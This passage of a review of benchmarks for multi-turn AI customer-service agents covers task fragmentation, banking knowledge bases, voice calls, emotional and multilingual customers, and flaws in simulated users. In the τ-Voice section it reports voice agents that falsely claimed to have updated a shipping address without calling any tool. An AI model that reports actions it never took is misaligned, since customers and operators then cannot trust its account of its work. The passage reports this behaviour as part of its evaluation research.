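Laban and colleagues also divide the loss into two parts. A model's *aptitude* on a task is the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they report that splitting the tasks lowered aptitude by 15% but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could mostly still solve the tasks, but less consistently.

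Part of this contrast comes from the definitions of aptitude and unreliability. If a model solves a pass-or-fail task in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it then solves the task in only five runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. Halving the success rate therefore changes only the unreliability score. This resembles a case where pass@k hardly changes while pass^k falls sharply.

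The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team had repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, and that the loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The biggest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

These losses seem to conflict with scores of 99% on telephone support, where information also arrives in pieces. The difference may lie in what the model is told. A support agent has a policy that tells it to identify the customer, check each possible fault and confirm the repair. Laban and colleagues gave their models no hint that more information was coming, because they wanted to see the models' default behavior.

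The simulated user's behaviour may also be part of the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the main cause is a mismatch between what users express and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. The simulated user in Laban's test is passive and doesn't correct a model's wrong assumptions. A real person told "three hours" might well object that the snowballs are melting. Some customers would miss such a mistake, though, as the simulated one did in τ-bench's lamp episode.

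Training can remove most of the performance loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher received the whole task at once, the student received it in pieces, and training moved the student's replies towards the teacher's. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. This supports the view that the models already had the ability but failed to use it in conversation.

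### Kinds of coordination error

Transcripts and rules from these benchmarks suggest several ways an agent can fail when working with a user on a problem it could solve alone.

One error is to give an instruction that the user can't follow. The policy for telephone support contains many terms such as "APN settings" and "MMSC URL", and the agent has to translate them into steps a caller can follow. The librarian, for example, wouldn't know what "APN" means. The agent can also make this error by asking for too much at once. In τ²-bench this usually adds only a turn, because the simulator replies that it can do one thing at a time, but a real caller might do the first step and forget the others.

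An agent can also make an unchecked assumption about the user's device. Several of the phone's tools are toggles, which turn a setting on if it is off and off if it is on. An agent that asks a caller to toggle roaming without first checking whether it is on may therefore turn it off. Assuming that the caller has carried out an instruction is just as risky. In one conversation in *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated caller says it is turning off airplane mode but never calls the tool, so the phone stays in airplane mode. The simulator is at fault here, but a person who pressed the wrong switch would make the same false report. An agent that believes the report will go on to look for a fault in the SIM card. In John's conversation, the agent avoided this by asking after each step whether the signal had returned.

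Sometimes one side doesn't tell the other a relevant fact, as when John didn't mention that his phone displayed an invalid SIM card. The agent can still learn such a fact by asking again, as long as it doesn't assume the first fault it finds is the only one. It can also lose track of a fact the user has already given it, as the τ-bench agent did when it exchanged only Yusuf's keyboard.

That exchange also involved a premature action, an error that is easier to make under dual control because the agent and user often have to act in a fixed order. Suppose a caller has no service because of an unpaid bill. The agent has to check that the bill is overdue and send a payment request. After the caller pays, the agent has to confirm that the records show the bill as paid before it lifts the suspension. The caller then has to restart the phone. If the agent lifts the suspension when the caller promises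 to pay, it has broken the policy. If it ends the call before the restart, the account is in order but the phone still doesn't work.

Hsu and Lu classify failures by where the episode stopped. A program assigns each failed episode to the first type that fits.

| Type | What happened |
|---|---|
| Never requested | The agent attempted no action and never approached anyone who had a missing fact |
| Requested but not obtained | The agent attempted no action; it approached someone who had a missing fact but didn't get it |
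| Obtained but not delivered | The agent had every fact it needed but attempted no action |
| Delivered but incorrect | The agent acted, but an action was wrong, missing or unnecessary |
| Correct but unconfirmed | The agent took all the right actions and the episode failed anyway |

When the agent had to work through six colleagues, failures caused by a missing fact fell from 37 out of 54 attempts with the weakest model to 10 out of 54 with the strongest. Failures in carrying out the action hardly changed, so the stronger models seem to have improved mostly at finding things out. Hsu and Lu do not credit or blame the agents alone, because a language model also plays each colleague. A missing fact may mean that the agent asked the wrong question or that a colleague gave a wrong answer to the right one.

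## Conversations with documents, speech, emotion and other languages

In Hsu and Lu's test, the agent had to get missing facts from colleagues, but an agent at a bank would more often have to find them in the bank's documents while the customer waits. Four benchmarks from 2026 each add a complication to the conversations of the τ-bench family: a large collection of documents, live speech, an emotional customer, or a language other than English.

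### A bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents

In τ-bench's shop and airline, the agent's prompt contains the whole policy and a description of every tool. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank where most of this information is in 698 short articles, totaling about 195,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Sierra released it in March 2026 as part of τ³-bench, along with the corrected task sets described earlier.

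The agent starts with 14 tools and a way to search the articles. The bank has another 51 tools that only the articles mention. For example, an article on replacing a card may give the name and inputs of the tool that orders a new one, and the agent can then run that tool through a general-purpose tool. An agent that never finds the article can't order the card, so a failed search leaves the database in the wrong state. Some of the tools belong to the customer, and the agent has to find those before it can ask the customer to use them. The average task requires 18.6 articles and 9.5 tool calls.

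In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the card's recent transactions, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead. The simulated customer can also introduce new facts at set points. In another task, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one of them was in a jacket pocket.

Articles written separately could contradict each other. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues had language models draw up a structured list of products with their fees, interest rates and other features, then write articles that each contained some of these facts. The researchers could also use the list to check that only one savings account met a customer's conditions. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each task could be solved using a short list of necessary articles.

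That list made it possible to compare two conditions. The agent either received exactly the articles it needed or had to search for them with shell commands. The table gives pass@1 for both.

| Model | Necessary articles supplied | Agent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 15.7% |
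| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 11.6% |

At release, GPT-5.2 had the best pass@1, at 25.5%, and no model passed more than 13.4% of the tasks on all four attempts when it had to search. By May 2026 the best pass@1 had risen to 37.4%, close to the best model's score in March with the right articles in its prompt. Stronger models have come out since, so the current best is probably higher.

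Searching was the smaller part of the problem. Giving the agent the articles, so that it had every fact it needed, removed about a fifth of Opus 4.5's failures and a tenth of GPT-5.2's.

A language model wrote an explanation of each failure, and Shi and colleagues grouped the explanations. In about 23% of failures, the agent searched inefficiently or made an assumption when the request was vague. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents considered only credit cards. In another 14.5%, the agent misjudged how products combine. One customer wanted the highest interest on savings, and agents recommended pairing an account with a credit card that adds a bonus rate, although a different account paid more without the card. In about 5%, the agent did things in the wrong order. If a customer wants to dispute a transaction and also raise a credit limit, for example,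 the agent needs to request the increase first, because the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending. In about 4%, the agent accepted something the records contradicted, such as a customer's claim that the bank had approved a dispute still under review.

With all 698 articles in the prompt, the best score was about 12%, less than half of what GPT-5.2 achieved by searching. Without any articles, the average was about 2%, which corresponds to two tasks that only test whether the agent avoids making things up.

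Agents with similar scores could differ greatly in speed. GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long as Opus 4.5 to complete a task. A customer using text chat might tolerate the wait, but a phone caller would probably hang up.

### Speaking and listening at the same time

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns the 278 shop, airline and telephone-support tasks of τ²-bench into spoken calls in which both sides can talk at once. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, including hesitations such as "um", and a speech synthesiser reads them in one of seven voices. A program can then add street noise, coughs and gaps in the signal before compressing the sound to telephone quality.

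The caller and the agent exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second. Simulated time stops between slices, so the model playing the caller can take as long as it needs to decide what to do. The caller model also reads a transcript of the agent's words instead of listening to them, so only the agent can mishear.

The caller normally waits for a second of silence before replying. While the agent is talking, a language model checks every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether the caller should say "mm-hmm". If the agent talks over the caller, the caller stops talking after a second. The agent should stop for a real interruption but keep talking through an "mm-hmm", a cough, or a remark to someone else in the room.

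In one call about a jigsaw puzzle, the agent says "Hello!" in the middle of the caller's first sentence. About a minute later, the caller cuts in with "Jigsaw first." The agent stops talking but then stays silent for five seconds, until the caller speaks again. When the caller says "Give me a moment" to someone else, the agent breaks off its question to answer, "Sure, take your time."

Ray and colleagues tested three voice models released between December 2025 and February 2026. The first two rows of the table show pass@1 for all 278 tasks, with each business counting equally. "Clean" calls have American accents, no background noise and no interruptions. The other rows describe how the agents behaved in realistic calls.

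| | Google Gemini Live | OpenAI Realtime | xAI Grok Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1, clean calls | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| pass@1, realistic calls | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Answers the caller and stops when interrupted | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| Ignores sounds that need no response | 54% | 6% | 57% |
| Interruptions by the agent per 100 caller turns | 21 | 14 | 84 |

OpenAI's agent always responded when it should have, but it also responded to almost every cough and "mm-hmm". An agent that simply stopped at any sound would produce much the same pattern.

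Speech also makes it harder to identify the customer. In a text conversation, the agent receives an email address exactly as typed, but in a call it can mishear a letter, and then the lookup fails and the policy doesn't allow the agent to continue. Agents had instructions in their prompt to ask callers to spell names and addresses letter by letter, but they still got them wrong, and this was the most common obstacle in the failures that Ray and colleagues examined. Barres and colleagues describe a similar problem with consent, in which noise drowns out the caller's "yes" to a cancellation and the agent keeps asking.

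Two raters examined 91 failed calls, all on tasks that either most of the agents or two text models had passed under easier conditions. They attributed 77 failures to the agent and 14 to the simulated caller. The agent's failures included 29 reasoning errors, 26 hearing errors and 12 fabrications, such as telling the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without calling a tool. Better hearing would therefore fix only some of the failures.

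On the same 278 tasks, GPT-5 scored 85% in text, 34 points above the best voice agent in clean calls and 47 above the best in realistic ones. But GPT-5 can reason silently for an extended time before it replies, while a voice agent has about a second. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 54% in text, only 3 points above the best voice agent in clean calls. On the telephone-support tasks, xAI's voice agent beat it by 58% to 34%. Much of the gap to GPT-5 could therefore come from the lack of time to reason. Separating the effect of reasoning time from that of speech would require running the same model on both typed and spoken versions of the tasks.

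In a second experiment, Ray and colleagues separated the effects of noise, accents and turn-taking by adding one at a time to clean calls in the shop tasks. Averaged over the three agents, pass@1 fell from 55% on clean calls to 51% with noise alone, 47% with interruptions and other turn-taking alone, and 44% with varied accents alone. All three together reduced it to 38%.

The effect of accents varied widely between companies. xAI's score fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell from 45% to 44%. A business that compared the two agents only on clean calls would slightly favour xAI's, which serves callers with other accents much worse. Smaller differences are less reliable because there are only 114 shop tasks. For example, xAI's score rose by 4 points when callers began to interrupt, but this is more likely to be chance than a real benefit. The accents also came from synthetic voices, so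 results with real speakers could differ.

### Customers who are anxious, angry or excited

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, October 2026) adds a description of the customer's mood to each script. It has 580 tasks in ten domains, including an airline, a shop, a telehealth service, a school and a bank.

The moods come from a list of 22 emotions in five families: anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment. Each emotion has three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust, which makes 594 combinations. A language model wrote ten descriptions of each combination. When a task's story suggests a certain feeling, a program finds the closest combination and adds one of its descriptions to the script.

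Ava Lopez, for example, wants to move the payment for an order from a nearly empty gift card to her Mastercard and then change the delivery address. Her script describes her as jumpy, in need of quick reassurance, and willing to trust the agent. In a trial where a person played the clerk, she asked the clerk to confirm that the new payment had gone through because she was nervous it "might fail again".

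The simulator's instructions tell it to show the emotion "aggressively" in every message and let it affect how much the customer cooperates. The customer can also walk out if the agent is dismissive, ignores a need for reassurance, or asks too many redundant questions, which is a way to fail that τ-bench doesn't have. Singh and colleagues generated 7,048 conversations for training with Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, and the customer walked out of 526 (7.5%). Frustrated and exasperated customers made up a larger share of the walkouts than of the other failures.

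With Qwen3-235B simulating the customer, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had a pass@1 of 55.9% and passed 32.2% of the tasks on all three attempts. GLM-5.3 scored 51.9% and 31.7%. Singh and colleagues take results like these as evidence that agents are fragile when customers are emotional.

Their own results give a strong reason for caution, because changing only the model that played the customer, with the same tasks and emotions, raised pass@1 by more than 20 points. When GLM-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B as the customer, GLM-5.3's pass@1 rose to 78.6%, and the share of tasks it passed on all three attempts more than doubled, to 66.5%. GLM-5.3 may have benefited from talking to a model by the same developer, but DeepSeek's pass@1 also rose by 22 points.

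Singh and colleagues also prepared a version of every task without the emotional description, so that researchers can compare the two. Their headline scores come only from the emotional versions, so they measure how often agents fail with emotional customers, but not how often the agents would fail the same tasks with a calm customer.

Many of the failures seem to have little to do with emotion. When a language model examined the failed conversations of eight agents, neglect of the customer's feelings made up less than 1.7% of the errors in every domain. The most common errors were misreading the request (15.9%), acting in the wrong order (13.7%) and giving a tool the wrong inputs (12.9%), all of which agents also make with calm customers. An agitated customer might well make these errors more frequent, for instance by explaining the request badly, but only the paired tasks could show by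 how much.

### From English into five other languages

In *SEATauBench* (June 2026), Nguyen, Adila and colleagues translated the shop, airline and telephone-support tasks into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese. Because translating everything at once would not have shown which part caused a low score, they compared four settings, with three attempts at each task.

| Setting | Conversation | Tool descriptions | Policy and records | pass@1 | pass^3 ÷ pass@1 |
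|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | English | 62% | 0.66 |
| Conversation only | Translated | English | English | 61% | 0.64 |
| Tools only | English | Translated | English | 55% | 0.60 |
| Everything | Translated | Translated | Translated | 51% | 0.62 |

The database is entirely in English. If a Thai agent sends a tool the Thai word for a seating class, a program converts it to the English value before running the tool, then translates the result back into Thai. The grader can therefore compare the same final records in every language.

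Translating only the conversation barely lowered scores on average. The fall to 55% for translated tools is misleading, because that figure averages two agents while the others average three. The missing agent is evidently Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the three. The other two, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, scored 66% and 45% in English, which also averages about 55%. Kimi-K2.5's detailed results with translated tools average about 78%, slightly above its 75% in English. Translated tool descriptions therefore seem to do little harm on their own.

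(A separate test with a mixture of up to five languages in the tool descriptions did find a drop, from 68% to 55%. But 68% is also well above what GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B averaged in English, so this comparison may have a similar problem.)

Translating everything lowers pass@1 the most, by 11 points from the English score and by 10 from the score with only the conversation translated. Translating the tools seems to have little effect, so the translated policy and records are the more likely cause. The agents' mistakes support this, because with everything translated they left out a required action about six times per 100 turns and broke a guideline about as often, but gave a tool a wrong input less than once. Of the five languages, Thai had the lowest pass@1, at 45%, and Chinese the highest, at 58%.

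The last column of the table is Nguyen and colleagues' measure of robustness:

```
ρ³ = pass^3 / pass@1
```

With three attempts per task, this ratio is the share of successful attempts that belong to tasks the agent passed every time. It can rise even when the agent succeeds less often. On the 50 airline tasks, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 75 of 150 attempts in English and passed 17 tasks all three times, for a ratio of 0.68. With everything in Thai, it succeeded in 69 attempts but passed 19 tasks all three times, for a ratio of 0.83. The ratio measures how concentrated an agent's successes are, but it doesn't replace pass^3.

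English results predict pass@1 in other languages better than they predict the ratio. Across nine combinations of agent and business, the correlation between English pass@1 and pass@1 in another language was between 0.90 and 0.96. For the ratio, the correlations ranged from 0.49 for Thai to 0.88 for Chinese. A company could use English tests to choose a promising agent for Thailand, but would need Thai tests to measure its consistency.

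Some of the loss may come from flaws in the test. Qwen3-235B also played the customer, and a language model that reviewed the conversations found serious customer errors in 21% of them in English and in 23–31% when everything was translated. Native speakers reviewed 1,004 translated passages and found only four that could change the correct action, but an automatic check found that 2,849 of 14,890 product names in the shop's translated orders didn't match its catalogue. Nguyen and colleagues corrected these names only after the experiments. The mismatches could have made the shop's tasks harder, and Qwen3-235B's score there fell from nearly 60% in English to 25%. But they don't explain the differences between languages, since Filipino had by far the fewest mismatches and its average score was no better than Indonesian's.

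### Which comparisons isolate a cause

The size of a loss depends heavily on what else changed between the two conditions.

| Change | Loss in pass@1 | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has to search for the bank's articles | 4–18 points | Irrelevant articles can distract it |
| GPT-5 in text to a voice agent in clean calls | 34–54 points | The model and its time to think |
| Clean calls to realistic calls | 5–14 points | Noise, accents and turn-taking change together |
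| American to varied accents, shop tasks | 1–18 points | The synthetic voice |
| Translated conversation | About 1 point | How well the simulated customer follows its script |
| Everything translated | About 11 points | The same, plus tools, policy and records |

Moving from text to speech produces the largest loss, but that loss is also the hardest to interpret. The accent test comes closest to changing only one thing, since the agent, the tasks and the other sound conditions stay the same. The test with supplied articles is nearly as well controlled, and it is useful in practice because it shows how much a company could gain from a better search system without changing the model.

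Point losses are also a poor way to compare tests with such different starting scores. Opus 4.5 could lose at most 39.7 points by having to search, because that was its score with the articles supplied. It lost 38% of its successes, the same share that xAI's agent lost with varied accents. The three agents in SEATauBench lost 18% of their successes when everything was translated. These percentages come from different models on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the difficulties for any single agent.

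τ-Emotion-Bench could provide an equally clean comparison. Researchers would need to run the calm and emotional versions of its 580 tasks with the same agents and the same simulator, and preferably repeat this with a second simulator, since changing the simulator moved the scores so much.

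## Mistakes made by the simulated user

A simulated customer can make a capable agent fail, for instance by hanging up before the agent has booked the flight. To find such mistakes, researchers compare what the simulator did with what its script told it to do. This comparison doesn't show whether the simulator behaves like a real person. A simulator can follow every instruction and still sound unlike a real customer, and real customers often forget or contradict what they came to say.

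### Six kinds of mistake

Most of the mistakes that researchers describe are of six kinds:

- The simulator contradicts its goal. In one airline task, Barres and colleagues told it to ask for a human agent if its outbound flight was no longer available. When that happened, it asked the agent to find other flights instead.
- It invents a fact. In *UserProxyBench*, a caller reported that a picture message had gone through and that "the little bar finished moving", although the phone's last check had failed.
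- It reveals too much. Another caller gave his name and telephone number in his first message, before the agent had asked for either.
- It skips a request. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, describe a traveller who should have asked for five car models in turn but gave up on the taxi after three and moved on to the restaurant.
- It ends the conversation early. A τ²-bench shop customer confirmed a change to an order and sent the stop marker in the same message, so the agent never got the chance to make the change.
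- It speaks as if it were the agent. In *Echoing* (2025), a hotel customer told the hotel's agent "I've saved that offer for you" and asked whether it needed anything else.

The frequency of each kind of mistake depends on the test. In *EVA-Bench*, a language model checks each call for user mistakes that could change the result. Of 714 flagged calls, 64% ended too early, and in 53% the user broke the script's rules for making choices. Many had both problems. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search health records, the most common reason for rerunning a conversation was that the user had left out a condition (42%), followed by early endings (20%).

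### Critical and harmless mistakes

Barres and colleagues counted both critical mistakes by the simulated user, which make the task impossible, and benign ones, after which the agent can still succeed. Most of the critical mistakes they found occurred when the simulated user ended the conversation too early or left out a condition. Invented details were usually benign because the agent could recover from them.

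*UserProxyBench* measured how much different mistakes by the simulated user affect the agent's score. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, seven different models played the user, and a language model checked each conversation against criteria drawn from the user's instructions. Straying from the goal was fairly rare, with 134 cases, but lowered the agent's pass rate by 52 points on average. Revealing information too early was the most common mistake, with 480 cases, and lowered the pass rate by only 4 points.

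A simulated user's mistake can make a test less valid even when it doesn't change the agent's score. When the user revealed too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call in the episodes it passed and asked fewer questions, so it received full marks for an easier task. The user departed from its instructions at least once in 24% of the successful episodes. A count of critical errors leaves out these mistakes because it includes only those that lower the agent's score.

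### How often the simulator goes wrong

For τ²-bench, two annotators read each of about 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| Tasks | Conversations | Any error | Critical errors | 95% interval for critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) | 8–21% |
| Shop | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) | 6–24% |
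| Telephone support | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) | 2–16% |

The published table omits the number of shop conversations, but six critical errors at a rate of 12% imply 50 conversations. The table also lists three critical errors in the telephone tasks, although its caption wrongly gives none.

The samples are large enough to show that the telephone caller made fewer errors overall, but not that it made fewer critical ones, since three cases against six could easily be chance.

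Later reviews found very different error rates. Shi and colleagues had two annotators read 194 of their banking conversations, and only 4 (2%) contained a critical error. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another test of agents that use tools, reports that 4 of 312 user replies (1.3%) were wrong, which would affect about 6% of conversations if each had five replies. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of these tests, used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors and reports much higher rates. GLM-5.2, the most accurate of the candidate simulators, made some error in 63% of its conversations with one of the agents and a critical error in 24%.

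Some of this spread probably comes from the reviewers, since a language model may count lapses that a person would excuse. A language model can also miss serious lapses. *UserProxyBench* used the phone's records to find 54 telephone conversations in which the caller never made a change that the solution required. In 23 of them, the model that graded the caller found nothing wrong.

### Why a phone is easier to simulate than a preference

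Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telephone support to the caller's tools. Because the mock phone supplies the answers, the simulator doesn't have to remember or invent them. The phone also limits what the caller can do, and its state changes only when someone uses a tool. In all eight errors in the telephone sample, the caller sent the marker for a transfer to a human before the agent had made the transfer.

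Giving the simulated user tools doesn't prevent every mistake. The caller who made up a report that a picture message had been sent could have used a tool to check. Tools also don't stop a caller from volunteering information. In *UserProxyBench*, all seven simulators broke their instructions more often on the telephone tasks than on the shop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in 91% of shop conversations but 47% of telephone ones.

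A customer who only has preferences is harder to constrain. In one airline script, Sophia Silva wants to repeat a flight she took on 10 May with a second passenger. If the price is above $500, she should drop the second passenger, and she will pay only with a single travel certificate. No device records whether the price condition has come up or what she has already agreed to, so the simulator has to work this out from the conversation at every turn. Barres and colleagues had not yet tried to extend their method to the shop and airline tasks.

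Teja and colleagues measured how well simulators keep track of such conditions. They wrote 500 travel scripts of about 900 words each, with instructions such as to try booking a hotel for Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. A program determined in advance which bookings would succeed, so almost every departure from the expected sequence was a simulator error.

With Qwen3-235B as the user, the share of scripts it followed exactly ranged from 63% to 93%, depending only on how the agent worded its replies. It did worst when the agent named only the task that had succeeded or failed, and best when the agent repeated the details of the attempt. Those replies served as the simulator's memory. An agent with a terse style could therefore get a lower score because its customers lose their place more often. (Confirming details is also good service, so part of that penalty may be fair.)

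The researchers then had the simulator write a private note before each message, listing what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. This raised the lowest result from 63% to 96% and nearly removed the effect of the agent's style. When the note listed the options but not the outcome of the last attempt, the simulator followed only 35% of the scripts, often booking a taxi and then asking for the remaining models too. The smallest model, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the full note (17%) than without it (25%).

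*ARGUS* keeps the user's remaining goals in a list outside the conversation, much like the agenda of 2007. The model can change this list only through a few fixed operations, and a separate step writes the message. With Qwen3-235B as the user, the simulated user's score for following instructions rose from 73% to 91% in the shop and from 75% to 87% at the airline. The agent's success rate rose from 50% to 64% in the shop but fell from 47% to 42% at the airline. The fall could be chance, or the less disciplined user may have been helping the agent by accident.

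### Excluding the affected calls

Another approach is to accept that the simulator will make mistakes and remove the affected episodes. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) did this in a test of telephone agents at an electricity company. A voice model played callers with two to four requests each, such as paying a bill and switching to paperless billing. Fourteen voice agents each handled 100 tasks three times, for a total of 4,200 calls.

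The researchers excluded 402 calls: 305 because the simulated caller didn't follow its instructions, 60 because the grader judged the call incorrectly, and 37 because the platform lost the session. Excluding them raised the overall completion rate from 27.2% to 29.1% but didn't change the order of the top five agents. Grok Voice ranked first, with 44.7%.

They excluded calls that had passed as well as calls that had failed, because a caller who skips a request can make a task easier. Only 36 of the 402 excluded calls had passed. If they had excluded only the failed calls, the completion rate would have been 29.8%. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes such a correction. It removes only the failures caused by the user or the environment, so it can never lower a score.

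Excluding every call in which the caller made a mistake, whether the agent passed or failed, doesn't remove all bias, because an agent's behaviour can trigger the caller's mistakes. One agent, Vapi, used filler phrases while it waited for a tool, and the caller often hung up even though it was instructed to wait. The exclusions removed 85 of Vapi's calls, compared with between 6 and 31 for each of the other agents. They raised Vapi's completion rate from 14.7% to 20.5% and moved it from last place to eleventh.

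The exclusions are fair to Vapi in one sense, since few real customers would hang up on hearing "one moment". But its new score is based on only 210 of its 300 calls, and nobody knows how the other 90 would have gone with a caller who waited. Its completion rate over all 300 would be between 14%, if all 90 had failed, and 44%, if all had passed, a range that covers nearly the whole league table. The researchers also checked most closely the calls that seemed suspicious, so ordinary-looking calls with a faulty caller may still be in the results.

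*EVA-Bench* reruns flagged calls instead of dropping them, so every agent has the same number of calls on every task. It had to rerun 12% of trials. The selection problem remains, however, because if an agent's pauses tend to make the caller hang up, the benchmark keeps only the calls in which the caller stayed on the line.

Some apparent caller mistakes occur even when the caller follows its script. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the caller considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 54% of those calls had failed. The caller had heard that a payment was recorded and had no way to check whether it was.

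### Auditing the simulator and the grader

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) audits a simulation that poses the same problem on a larger scale, although it has no customer. Ahmed and Khalil first had GPT-6.1 Sol direct two human workers in Cairo over chat to build as many desk lamps as possible. They then built a simulated version in which a language model plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city, using a file of facts taken partly from the real attempt. Another model counts the finished lamps.

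Ahmed and Khalil ran the simulation in rounds of ten trials and in most rounds had Claude Opus audit each trial. The auditor read all of the simulator's inputs and outputs, looked for errors by the simulator or the grader, and estimated the chance that each error had changed the lamp count. They fixed the errors it found and ran a new round. They stopped at round 18, the first in which no error was likely to have changed a lamp count and the counts were close to what the auditor thought fair.

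In that round, the auditor judged seven trials fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair. In the partly fair trial, a simulated technician refused three times to take on more work, although the facts allowed it. When testing stops at the first round that passes, that round may have passed by luck. The researchers later ran three more rounds with Opus as the agent, and one would have failed their conditions. A human reviewer who checked four of the audits agreed with 13 of their 19 findings and judged that five others were not errors.

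The audits could not detect errors in the facts that the simulated users were given. Real technicians had missed three of five promised times, but in the file of facts only one technician was ever late. The simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises, as the file specified. Ahmed and Khalil noticed this only when they compared the simulated rate of delays with the real one. They estimate that the error added 0.04 lamps to the average of 9.2 in trials where the agent had a page of advice, but between 1.2 and 2.3 lamps if they assume that delays on the last day would have lasted two hours.

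The audits also could not verify facts that nobody had observed, such as the stock of shops the workers never visited. An audit of a simulated customer has the same limits. If the script names the wrong credit card, a simulator that asks for that card still passes the audit.

### How critical errors limit the score

If a share *e* of episodes contains a critical simulator error, even a perfect agent fails those episodes:

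```
pass@1 ≤ 1 − e
pass^k ≤ (1 − e)^k        if errors strike every attempt at random
```

The table applies this to the error rates that Barres and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found.

| Tasks | Critical errors | Highest pass@1 | Highest pass^4 | Highest pass^8 | Highest pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 13% | 87% | 57% | 33% | 6% |
| Shop | 12% | 88% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| Telephone support | 6% | 94% | 78% | 61% | 29% |
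| Banking | 2.1% | 98% | 92% | 85% | 66% |

Simulated-user errors that hardly matter for one attempt can largely determine a score for consistency over repeated attempts. If the simulated customer had a 13% error rate, a flawless airline agent would look unreliable after eight attempts, and the customer's errors would cause all of its failures.

This is the worst case for a given error rate. If the simulator always failed on the same 13% of tasks and never on the others, the limit on pass^k would stay at 87% for every k. The actual limit is probably between these two cases. Teja and colleagues found that longer scripts produce more mistakes, which concentrates errors on certain tasks, but the simulator's random choice of words spreads them across attempts.

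The limit can also be too strict, because the agent can sometimes pass a task even when a simulated user's error stops it from acting. In some airline tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so the agent can get full marks when the simulated customer ends the conversation early.

One could try to correct a score by dividing it by 1 − *e*, which would raise GPT-4.1's 74% on the shop tasks to 84%. The correction assumes that critical errors are as likely in episodes the agent would have passed as in those it would have failed. If the errors occur mostly in long, difficult tasks, the corrected score is too high.

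High scores limit how common critical errors can be. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on the telephone tasks, above the 94% limit, so such errors must have been much rarer in those runs than in the 2025 sample. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of 507 tasks on all 20 attempts. If critical errors occurred at random and equally often on every task, a result that high would be unlikely unless they affected fewer than about 4% of episodes.

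## How simulated users compare with real people

Two studies in 2026 measured how much simulated customers differ from real people. They had people play the customers in τ-bench and left the automatic grading unchanged.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play customers in chats with an agent, GPT-5.2. Each participant read a task's instructions beside the chat window, played the customer described, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 shop and airline tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

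Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks but a wider range of people. They chose 18 shop tasks and recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, divided by country, dialect and age (one group had only 22). Each participant did four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

### What people do differently

People write many more very short messages than simulators do. The table compares the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

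| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression, such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number. A participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same name and zip code in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to finish the task, and GPT-4o took three.

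Simulated customers also volunteer details earlier than real people do. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

Simulated users and real people also react differently to mistakes. When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, a participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice and offered no further help. In the same task with GPT-4o as the user, the agent said that a booking didn't match the trip the user had described. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and suggested that the agent add three bags to the first booking in the meantime.

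The counts of such reactions are the least reliable of these figures because a program searched for certain words in all of the user's messages, not only those that followed an agent error. It also counted "instead" as a sign of a changed approach, although a shop customer may use the word to choose a colour.

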